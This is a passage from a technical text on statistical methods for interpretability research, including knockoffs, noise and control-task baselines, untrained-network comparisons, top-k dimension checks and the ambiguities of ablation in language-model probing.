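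As evidence that the selected latents are real, the paper reports that their average W is 5.40 times the average size of W among the rest. It also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79, which is the difference between the group averages divided by a typical standard deviation within the groups. But W itself defines the groups, so they are bound to differ in W. Selecting the largest 129 of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a Cohen's d of about 2.7, which is higher than the paper's. The ratio would be about 2.0, which is lower than the paper's 5.40, but a lasso inflates the ratio by pushing many coefficients towards zero. A fair comparison needs a measure that played no part in the selection, such as accuracy on new sentences. The paper gives only a training accuracy of 77.4%, which one passage attributes to the selected latents alone and another to all 512 latents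 together with their copies.

A latent that fails to reach the threshold may still carry signal, just as a large p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. The study's figures suggest that it missed some informative latents. Of the 512 W values, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. If uninformative latents split evenly between positive and negative, the surplus of about 150 is a rough lower estimate of the number of informative ones, with a margin of about 40 either way. This count misses informative latents whose copies are too similar to them, because those would also split almost evenly. A latent that carries plenty of information about sentiment is still a true null for this method if it adds nothing to the other 511. And since the 512 were the most active latents, the proportion that are informative is weak evidence about the other 32,256.

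Under this method, about half of all uninformative latents are expected to have a negative W. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative values as a sign that those latents are actively misleading, but that explanation is unnecessary.

The study chose the 512 latents by average activation, without using the labels, so the choice doesn't bias the test. It also set the threshold correctly by the rule. If no latent were informative and the copies were adequate, about as many latents would have W below −0.158 as above 0.158. In fact, at most 11 are below and 129 are above, a difference far too large to be chance. Many of the selected latents very probably help to predict sentiment given the others. The evidence is strongest for those with W well above 0.445, since no latent has a negative W of that size.

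One could test how much the normal copies matter by keeping the real latents and generating artificial labels from a known subset of, say, 50 latents. Running the method on many such label sets would show what share of its selections is false. This test takes only computing time, and it would be a better basis for the 10% figure than the theorem.

None of these corrections shows whether the model uses the features selected. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make this point about error control in general and cite the knockoff study as one example. In one case, chosen afterwards as an illustration, they used Benjamini–Hochberg to select 39 latents for a task in which Gemma-2-9B completes sentences about the languages of different countries. For the prompt about Turkey, switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability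 of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

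## Baselines from noise features, control tasks and untrained networks

A small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis being tested. Researchers can check for other explanations of large coefficients by running the same analysis on something that lacks the claimed property, such as columns of noise, arbitrary labels or an untrained network. If the coefficients are just as large there, the size of the original ones is not evidence of that property.

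Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise dimensions | Appends shuffled copies of the dimensions and refits the probe | How large a coefficient can a dimension get with no link to the label or to the real dimensions? |
| Control task | Gives every word an arbitrary label | How well can the probe do by memorising words? |
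| Random rotation | Rotates the activation space before fitting a lasso probe | Are the original axes special for this label? |
| Full reinitialisation | Replaces all the network's weights with random ones | How much can the probe find in a network that has learned nothing? |
| Reinitialised blocks, trained embeddings | Keeps the vector that the network looks up for each token and randomises the layers after it | How much do the trained layers add to the embeddings? |

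A result can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. For example, a coefficient in a probe for tense may be far larger than the coefficient on any noise feature, even though a probe on an untrained network predicts tense just as well.

### Noise dimensions

For a BERT layer with 768 dimensions, the procedure is:

1. Standardise the activations, copy the whole table and shuffle the rows of the copy, so that each example is paired with another example's activation vector. If tokens from one sentence are dependent, shuffle by sentence.
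2. Append the 768 shuffled columns to the real ones and refit the probe.
3. Record the largest absolute coefficient among the shuffled columns.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off for the real coefficients.

A single shuffle is too lenient. If no real dimension had any signal and all 1,536 columns behaved alike, the largest coefficient would still belong to a real dimension half the time. With 50 noise columns, that would happen 94% of the time, because 768 of the 818 columns would be real.

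Shuffled copies are better than normally distributed noise because each copy has the same values as its original, including any extreme ones. But adding them doubles the number of columns, which makes overfitting worse. With 1,536 dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate randomly labeled examples if there are fewer than about 3,070 of them, twice the threshold for 768 dimensions.

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) considers whether shuffled rows could serve as knockoffs. Shuffling whole rows keeps all the correlations among the copies and breaks their link with the label, as intended. Its main weakness is that it also breaks the correlations between the copies and the real dimensions, which matters because a penalised probe shares weight between correlated dimensions.

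In the earlier example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, ridge gives the second an average coefficient of 0.225, although its true coefficient is zero. A shuffled copy of the second dimension is unrelated to the first, so the copy's coefficient averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The second dimension's coefficient is far larger than that, which produces a false positive. A knockoff of the second dimension would also have a correlation of 0.9 with the first. If we add one, the second dimension and its knockoff both get an average coefficient of 0.187, so the false positive disappears.

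Shuffling each column separately is worse, because the copies then lose their correlations with one another as well. Without a penalty, the standard error is 0.023 for the second dimension's coefficient but only 0.010 for the coefficient of a separately shuffled copy, so the real coefficient would fall outside the copy's 95% range about 39% of the time by chance alone. *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations* (2018) also cites lost correlations as the reason not to build knockoffs by permutation.

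The noise baseline is therefore most useful for rejecting claims. A dimension whose weight is no larger than the weights on shuffled columns does not belong on a list of "tense neurons", but a dimension with a larger weight may only be correlated with one that matters.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training labels even if the network represents little beyond the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word.

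For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequencies in the real task, so both tasks had the same mix of labels. Grammatical information doesn't help with the control task. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess for words that were not in the training set.

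They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
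| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe can memorise nearly all the arbitrary tags. Even the linear probe gets 71% of them right.

Regularisation changes selectivity much more than it changes accuracy. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10, so that it compresses each activation vector to ten numbers before choosing a tag, lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and raises selectivity by 7 points. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. Training on fewer sentences did make them more selective for parts of speech.

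On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a ridge penalty raised the selectivity of a probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 points, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Only some penalty strengths gave both high accuracy and high selectivity, so researchers also have to report the strength they chose.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was almost as accurate on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But control accuracy was about 76% on the untrained layer and 65% on the trained one, so the probe on the trained layer was more selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must rely more on something else that predicts part of speech.

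One of several objections to control tasks, raised in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that a word has the same tag in every context. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control-task tag never changes. The best model for the control task is a pure memoriser, so performance on it gives little evidence of how a probe handles words whose label depends on context.

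*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due only to the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The activations contain word identity, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

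*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises memorising directly, because a probe that memorises needs a long description. The paper also shows that the measure doesn't require the same tuning of the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among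 states at the same position.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes scored higher than control probes trained on labels shuffled within positions, by an average of about 0.28 on a LLaMA model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which slightly favours the real probes, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

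Selectivity describes a whole probe, but control tasks can also test single coefficients. Suppose "said" makes up 10% of the 20,000 verb tokens in a dataset. If a dimension's activation on "said" is one standard deviation above its mean, the label of that word shifts the dimension's correlation with tense by about 0.1. With 20,000 independent tokens, a typical chance correlation would be only 0.007. A dimension that only responds to "said" can therefore appear to encode tense. To check for this, the researcher can assign each distinct verb a random tense, use that tense for every occurrence of the verb, refit the probe and record the largest coefficient. Repeating this 999 times gives a cut-off that accounts for common words.

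Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran a similar check on single dimensions of the residual stream. They scored each dimension by how well its sign separated 50 words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary, with 0.5 meaning no separation and 1 meaning perfect separation. Across four language models, the best dimension for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens and found the best dimension for each. The 95th percentile of these scores was between 0.63 and 0.65, so a best dimension that scored 0.62 would be no better than one for an arbitrary list of words.

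### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They describe the experiment in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*.

They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a cut-off of p < 0.001 without correcting for multiple tests. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller region in the spinal column appeared active. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass this cut-off by chance. When they controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no active voxels remained, even when they allowed a rate of 25%.

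Bennett and colleagues checked the 260 relevant papers that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 and found that about a quarter had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

An untrained network is the closest equivalent to the salmon for language models, but it does contain information about its input. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so a proper correction removed every result. An untrained network gives each token its own random vector, so "terrible" always enters the network as the same vector. Averaging the vectors over a sentence preserves some information about its words, and random layers degrade that information without erasing it. A probe trained on labelled reviews can therefore learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. Because that association is real, correcting for multiple tests will not remove it.

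### Probes on reinitialised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) turns this comparison into a significance test. The researchers train the same probe on the real network and on 100 randomly reinitialised versions, count how many of the random versions do at least as well as the real one, and convert that count to a p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels.

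The sentiment probes used BERT's activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, the probe on the trained network did far better than guessing, but the test found no significant difference between it and the probes on reinitialised networks. The gap between the trained and reinitialised networks widened in later layers, so training may have added something that the test missed.

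For part-of-speech tags, they used 500 sentences and probed individual tokens. Only the middle layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random ones, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. We would expect this if most words nearly always have the same tag.

The third experiment used probes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks after them. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after all the random blocks. The trained network did slightly better than the random version in most layers, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of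 the random results.

For the place names, full reinitialisation would have made geographical information that was already in the embeddings appear to come from the trained blocks. Keeping the trained embeddings in the baseline avoids this, but hides whatever training put into them. Full reinitialisation is therefore the right baseline for testing whether the network learned geography. Testing whether the later layers compute geography requires trained embeddings with random blocks.

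Guessing is also a poor benchmark for small datasets, because accuracy on noise isn't always 50%. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements about India. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones happen to land in the training set, a probe may learn that India means "true". If it does, it scores 25% on the test set, which has one true and three false statements. An untrained network is a fairer comparison, because a probe trained on it with the same split is subject to the same bias.

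*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) suggests a task whose answer can't be read linearly from the tokens as a useful contrast, and tests one on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. The probes had to distinguish a Python keyword or function name used as such from the same token elsewhere, for example "for" at the start of a loop and "for" inside a comment. In the residual stream, median accuracy was 65% on the untrained network and 99.9% at the end of pretraining. On the untrained network's feedforward neurons, it was 80%. Probes with shuffled labels scored 50%, so random layers pass on some useful information even in this task, probably because they mix in neighbouring tokens such as quotation marks.

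A trained network can contain the information even when the random baseline is strong. *The Dead Salmons* stresses that BERT's early and late layers do contain part-of-speech information. The comparison measures how much training adds. That increment matters for a claim that the network has learned to represent sentiment, but not for a monitor that detects negative reviews, since a probe that uses leftover word identities to predict sentiment works just as well on those reviews.

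### Comparing single coefficients with an untrained network

All these experiments compare accuracies, so they don't show whether any one coefficient is unusual. Comparing dimension 300 of the trained network with dimension 300 of a reinitialised one doesn't show this either, because the numbering of dimensions is arbitrary when all the weights are random. Swapping dimensions 300 and 301 throughout the network, along with their weights, gives another network that was equally likely to arise. Averaging the coefficient of dimension 300 over 100 random networks therefore shows how coefficients are distributed in random networks generally, not anything specific to position 300.

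There is a partial exception when the embeddings are trained. In Pythia's residual stream, each block adds its output to what is already there, so dimension 300 still includes entry 300 of the trained embedding even if the blocks are random. If dimension 300 has a large coefficient in both the trained network and the one with random blocks, the signal probably comes from the embeddings. This comparison doesn't work for feedforward neurons, because their incoming weights are all random.

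Otherwise, the comparison has to use a quantity that doesn't depend on position. The largest coefficient is one option, but a probe that predicts better usually has larger coefficients overall, so a trained network can have the larger maximum without relying more on any single dimension. A measure of concentration avoids this problem, because doubling every coefficient leaves it unchanged:

1. Fit the probe to standardised activations from the trained network, square the coefficients, and compute the share of the total that belongs to the largest one or the top 5%.
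2. Do the same for 100 reinitialised networks, with the same texts and labels.
3. Count how many of the random networks have a share at least as large as the trained one, and compute the p-value as before.

The raw share is easy to overinterpret. If 768 coefficients were random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest 5% by magnitude would have about 28% of the total squared weight, and the largest one would typically have about 1.4%, or 11 times an equal share.

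A weaker signal often leads to a stronger lasso penalty, which concentrates the weight on fewer dimensions. The probe on a random network could therefore look more concentrated than the probe on the trained one because of the penalty alone, so it makes sense to also compare them at several fixed penalties.

Wilam uses this kind of measure on OpenCoder's 147,456 feedforward neurons, but with a difference between average activations for each neuron instead of a probe coefficient. A programming construct counts as concentrated only if the top 5% of neurons have a clearly larger share of the sum of squared differences than in an untrained network. The neurons must also respond more consistently when the prompts are drawn again.

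Even in the untrained network, the lists of top neurons from two separate draws of prompts overlapped by 28%, whereas random lists would overlap by 5%. At the first trained checkpoint, the overlap was 84%. A list that partly replicates on new data is therefore no evidence of training, since random weights also make some neurons respond to some inputs more than others.

If the probe's weight is more concentrated for the trained network than for nearly all the random ones, training has probably aligned information relevant to the label with a few dimensions. The test doesn't identify those dimensions, so a claim about dimension 412 still needs its own test on the trained network.

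### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Probing the latents of a sparse autoencoder does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though each latent is supposed to correspond to a meaningful feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them, some of which kept the trained embeddings.

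They then scored the latents with a common automatic method. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent most and writes an explanation, such as "words about cooking". It is then given new examples with some tokens marked, and uses the explanation to judge which markings match the latent's real activations. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

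In another version, every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, and scores were close to chance. The high scores on random networks therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If an activation vector is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active but have new directions, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to find them.

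The latents in trained networks did respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features, whereas those in random networks usually remained tied to one or a few tokens. The paper therefore concludes only that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that they find nothing real.

In Enkhbayar's knockoff study of sentiment in Pythia-70M, a latent that responds to "terrible" would help to predict sentiment even if the network were untrained. Repeating the analysis on randomised versions of the model would show roughly how many selected latents to expect without training.

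Later work has looked for measures that better separate the two cases. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high explanation scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features don't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed. It proposes stability across seeds as an additional check. Retraining an autoencoder can produce quite different latents, whereas refitting a logistic probe with a new seed returns the same coefficients.

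Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept those parts at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of how well individual latents predict known concepts, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

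Their most successful baseline is only partly random, because training can move each latent's direction until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8. At that limit, the learned component perpendicular to the starting direction is 0.6 times the length of the whole vector. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of that size can carry a lot of learned structure. Still, because the gaps in these scores are small, a large probe coefficient on a latent is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own features.

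## Checking the selected dimensions by prediction and ablation

Suppose a researcher selects the 50 dimensions with the largest coefficients in a probe for verb tense. The researcher can check this selection directly by measuring how well those 50 dimensions predict tense on their own, which tests how much information about tense they contain. The researcher can also change those dimensions inside the network and see whether its output changes, which tests whether the network uses them.

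### Random subsets as a baseline

The prediction check has four steps:

1. Split the data by document into a training set and a test set, and rank the dimensions using only the training set.
2. Train a fresh probe on the top k dimensions and measure its accuracy on the test set.
3. Draw 999 random sets of k dimensions, train the same kind of probe on each, and measure its accuracy on the same test set.
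4. Count the random sets that do at least as well as the top k, and turn the count into a p-value as with shuffled labels.

Using the test set to rank the dimensions would be double dipping.

Comparing the top-ranked dimensions with random subsets shows whether the ranking does better than an uninformed choice. Researchers often compare them with the lowest-ranked dimensions instead, but that test is too easy. Even a mediocre ranking tends to put the least useful dimensions at the bottom, so the top ones will usually perform better.

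Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained linear classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small subsets of the 768 dimensions in each BERT layer. These are the average accuracies across layers and parts of speech:

| Dimensions kept | Largest ridge weights | Largest difference in means | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 92% | 81% |
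| 50 | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 70 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The 100 selected dimensions give 98% accuracy, while 100 random ones give 92%. That gap of 6 percentage points grows to 14 with 30 dimensions, so comparing the selected dimensions with random ones is more informative when few are selected.

Fan and colleagues take the random subsets' success as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task, but redundancy could also explain it. Suppose 200 of the 768 dimensions carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise, and each gives 62% accuracy alone. A random set of 30 dimensions contains about eight of these, which together reach about 80%. A random set of 100 contains about 26, which reach about 94%. Any 30 of the 200 informative dimensions reach 95%. A ranking that beats random subsets has therefore found informative dimensions, but there may be others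 that work just as well.

Text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and classifiers use to represent whole texts, are similarly redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that removing a random half of the dimensions causes only a minor loss in retrieval and classification performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that keeping random dimensions works about as well as keeping the first ones.

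Very small sets of dimensions can also predict well because of redundancy. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) examines BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks. On all but one task, the best pair of dimensions, chosen on validation data, nearly matched the full set on test data. The five best pairs all gave comparable results, so one pair's success doesn't show that the network stores the answer only in those two dimensions.

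### Separating the ranking from the classifier

The accuracy of a top-k probe also depends on the classifier, which can hide a bad ranking or spoil a good one. Antverg and Belinkov ran the main controlled comparison of the two. They took word representations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT and studied 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

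- **Probe weights:** the average absolute weight of each neuron in a linear probe, a simplified version of the ranking by Dalvi and colleagues.
- **Gaussian probe:** a classifier that models the activations for each label as normally distributed. Starting from nothing, it repeatedly adds whichever neuron improves its performance most.
- **Difference in means:** the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations for two labels, summed over all pairs of labels. This requires no probe.

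They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top neurons of each ranking, up to 150.

When the classifier was held fixed, the original ranking generally beat a random one, which beat the reversed one, as expected. But in about half of the 156 combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons.

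The Gaussian classifier was more accurate in many of these comparisons, including most of those on part of speech. It was also less selective than the linear classifier, which suggests that it was memorising words. Memorisation helps with part of speech because pronouns, determiners and other function words are few and frequent. In other cases the Gaussian classifier was much less accurate because few informative neurons had normally distributed activations. Its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label. A researcher who tested each ranking only with its own classifier would have mistaken these differences between classifiers for differences between rankings.

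The comparison is fairer when every ranking is tested with the same classifier. With few neurons, even the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than using the ranking from its own weights, but with larger sets it did better using its own. This is probably because a probe weight reflects what a neuron adds to the other 767, whereas the Gaussian method selects each neuron for what it adds to the few already chosen. Ranking by difference in means usually did worse than both.

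Antverg and Belinkov tested such differences for significance across the 156 combinations. The combinations are not independent because they include several layers for the same words, so the p-values are probably too small. But the main patterns also appeared in a second model, XLM-R.

### Testing the overlap between two lists

If a network represents grammatical number in the same place for Spanish and French, probes for the two languages should select many of the same dimensions. To judge an overlap, we compare it with the overlap expected by chance. If two lists each contain 100 of the 768 dimensions, chosen at random, each dimension on the first list has a 100/768 chance of being on the second, so the expected overlap is 100 × 100/768, or 13.0. The expected number of dimensions common to three such lists is 100 × (100/768)², or 1.7.

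The exact probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For two lists of 100, the standard deviation of the overlap is about 3.1, and an overlap of 19 or more happens by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Antverg and Belinkov ranked layer 7 neurons by difference in means and found 70 shared neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and French, about 18 standard deviations above the expected 13. The rankings from probes overlapped less across languages, and those from the Gaussian probe hardly overlapped at all.

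This test assumes that every dimension is equally likely to appear on a random list, which is doubtful. Ranking by the raw difference in means favours dimensions with high variance, so two lists for unrelated attributes would probably share more than 13 dimensions. A better test is to shuffle the labels in both datasets, recompute both lists and record their overlap, repeating this 999 times. An overlap as large as 70 might well still be significant under this test, but a modest one might not.

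The assumption matters even more when there are many neurons. Cavus and colleagues used the hypergeometric test on short lists of neurons from the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B. The expected overlap between their lists of ten and four neurons was about 0.0001, so a single shared neuron gave a p-value of 0.0001. That is strong evidence against random selection, but a lasso probe for an unrelated label might also select that neuron.

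Conversely, two lists can have no overlap and still carry much the same information. Cavus and colleagues selected neurons for biomedical questions and for general web questions, and the two sets did not overlap. Yet the probe trained on web questions scored an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones. Even on the same data, at most a quarter of the neurons selected by lasso were among the top neurons of a ridge probe. Correlated neurons can replace one another in a probe, so it helps to find each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron on the other list.

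### Searching for the best k dimensions

The two dimensions that best predict a label individually may not be the best pair, because they may carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues search directly for the best set instead of ranking dimensions. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero coefficients.

There are about 2.2 trillion ways to choose five dimensions from 768, so trying them all is rarely practical. One search method, optimal sparse probing, uses an algorithm that can rule out many sets without fitting each one, and proves that the set it returns fits the training data best. It is feasible only when k, the number of dimensions to select, is small. Another method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, retrains on them and repeats until k are left.

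For small k, the optimal search largely avoids the objection about confusing rankings with classifiers, because it doesn't depend on a ranking that might be poor. But to save time, both methods first discard all but the neurons with the largest difference between class means, so the search finds the best set only among those that remain. This filter removes pure suppressors, which is appropriate when looking for neurons that carry a concept, but not when looking for the most accurate small monitor. The best of trillions of sets will also partly fit noise, so its accuracy still has to be measured on held-out data.

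Gurnee and colleagues applied these methods to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. In early layers, features such as the compound "social security" appeared as combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as Python code, but they caution that no available method can prove this.

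They also explain how a probe's errors can show that a neuron is mislabeled. Suppose a one-neuron probe for French text is nearly always right when it classifies text as French, but misses much of the French text. The neuron may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. If the probe instead finds all the French text but also classifies a lot of Spanish as French, the neuron may respond to something broader or to several unrelated features.

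Later work supports the finding that small sets predict well, but casts doubt on whether the sets are unique. Cavus and colleagues repeated their lasso selection on bootstrap samples and measured the Jaccard similarity of the resulting sets (the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct ones). The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. For comparison, two lists of ten neurons that share seven would score 0.54. An optimal search would be unstable too, because replacing a neuron with a near-copy barely changes the fit.

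Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found somewhat more stable sets. They trained lasso probes to distinguish AI-generated from human text, using all 9,216 dimensions across BERT's 12 layers at the token that summarises the text. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 dimensions appeared in at least 80% of 15 fits, though the fits shared much of their training data, which makes agreement more likely. In a harder test, they selected dimensions without using any text from one family of generators, then tried to detect that family's text. Probes restricted to the 91 to 125 selected dimensions were 76% to 94% accurate, compared with 89% to almost 100% for probes on all the dimensions.

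### Changing the dimensions inside the network

These prediction tests don't show that the network uses the selected dimensions. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared how well units predict a class with how much the network relies on them to recognise it, using four image-recognition networks. For a class such as "bookcase", they divided the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups, based on how selectively each unit responded to the class and on its average activation. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set the group's units to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

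The probes did best on the most selective groups, including those that responded less to the class than to other images. But many of these groups did little damage when switched off. Switching off the group that was both highly selective and highly active did the most damage, usually by a wide margin. Activity may matter partly because switching off a unit means setting it to zero, which changes little if its activation is already close to zero.

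Antverg and Belinkov had similar trouble with ablation in multilingual BERT. Whichever ranking they used, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predicted words. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words or stray punctuation instead of the same word with a different tense or gender.

Shifting the activations towards another label worked much better than setting them to zero. To change a word's gender, they took the difference between the average activations for the two genders and added a multiple of it to each selected neuron. The multiple was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and smaller for lower-ranked ones. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they shifted the 50 neurons with the largest difference in means. The model then made errors in 49% of its predictions, and 37% of all predictions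 were the right word in the wrong gender. When they set the same 50 neurons to zero, the error rate was 1% and no word changed gender.

In most cases, neurons chosen by difference in means produced more of the intended changes than neurons chosen by either probe, and did so with fewer neurons. An exception was English tense in the last layer, where 60 neurons chosen by probe weights changed the tense in 51% of predictions, compared with 46% for 30 neurons chosen by difference in means. In XLM-R, the two rankings were about equally effective.

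The intervention also favours the difference-in-means ranking. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the gap between that neuron's class averages, and this ranking picks the neurons with the widest gaps, so its shifts move the activations furthest. A fairer comparison would make the total shift the same length for every ranking.

### Why a null ablation result is ambiguous

If switching off a dimension has no measurable effect, the network may not use that dimension. There may also be too few examples to detect a small effect, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

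Redundancy within the layer can hide the effect of ablating a single dimension. If the next layer averages ten copies of a signal, removing one copy removes a tenth of the signal, which may not change any prediction. Ablating the whole correlated group of dimensions is a better test.

The second is that the ablation may not remove the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale:

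λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original text, a′ is its activation on a matching text with the opposite label, m is the midpoint of the two, and v is the value the researcher substitutes. Setting λ = 1 keeps the original activation, λ = 0 substitutes the midpoint, which removes the difference between the labels, and λ = −1 substitutes a′.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.2 on a past-tense verb and 0.2 on its present-tense form, so the midpoint is 1.2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −1.2 for the past-tense verb, which is more than a full swap, and λ = 1.2 for the present-tense verb, which slightly strengthens the present-tense signal. A researcher who tested only present-tense verbs would see almost no effect, even if the network relied heavily on this neuron.

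The third explanation is that later layers may compensate for the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds this kind of compensation in many later layers of different models, though it is noisy and incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the log-odds of the answer "true", and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 1. Switching off the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the log-odds fall by only 2. That is the first neuron's correct net effect on the answer, but it understates the neuron's direct contribution of 3.

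They tested this in four language models that classified statements as true or false. They varied the strength of the signal in one or two important neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 counteracted it. They had chosen the 81 for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so these fractions may not hold for neurons in general.

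### Effects from unnatural activations

A positive result can mislead too, because an intervention can put the network into a state that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every substituted value comes from a real example. Suppose the activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

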